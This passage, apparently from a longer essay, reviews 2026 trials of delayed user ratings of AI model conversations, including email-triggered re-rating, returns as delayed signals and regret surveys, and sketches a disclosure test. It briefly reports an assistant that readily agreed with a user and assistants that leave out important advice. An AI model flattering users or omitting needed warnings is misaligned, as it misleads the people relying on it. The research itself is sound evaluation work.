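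In November 2026, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues published *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a trial of delayed ratings. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as travel, shopping and homework. When a participant later opened an email that seemed related to one of the conversations, the extension showed the conversation again and asked for new ratings.

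Participants rated 71 of their 182 recorded conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, a statistically significant change. Relevance ratings also fell more often than they rose, by 36 to 18, but not significantly. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently to colleagues, one of whom then told her that the policy had been repealed. A delayed rating can catch this kind of omission, but the delay alone didn't reveal it to her.

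The trial had eight participants, and homework made up 69% of the conversations, so it mainly shows that the method can work. No comparison group rated its conversations again without a related email, so some of the fall in trust may have come from rereading the answers more critically. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the AI agreed with her.

The email trigger misses advice that an assistant leaves out. Someone who books a hotel on an assistant's advice gets a confirmation email, which triggers a request to rate the advice again. If the assistant never tells someone to see a doctor, that person has no appointment, so there is no email to trigger a request.

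An assistant could also learn from what people do instead of asking them. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests treating a returned purchase or a cancelled booking as a delayed sign of bad advice, though nobody has established that this works over long periods. This approach would avoid the politeness that inflates ratings, but it needs an action to learn from.

Asking directly about regret doesn't guarantee a clear result either. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a multi-session trial of personalised chatbots, people who used personalised versions reported no more regret about their decisions or what they had shared than the control group did. They may have had nothing to regret, or they may not have realised it yet.

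None of these trials ran the disclosure test. It would be easier to run on an assistant than on a feed, because a developer can go back to the same question and produce a fuller answer. A week after the conversation about schools, the developer could show the mother the sentence about lead in the water and ask whether the assistant should have included it. A developer could ask a random sample of users the same question without waiting for anyone to be harmed, provided that someone had checked the added sentences and that urgent warnings went out at once.
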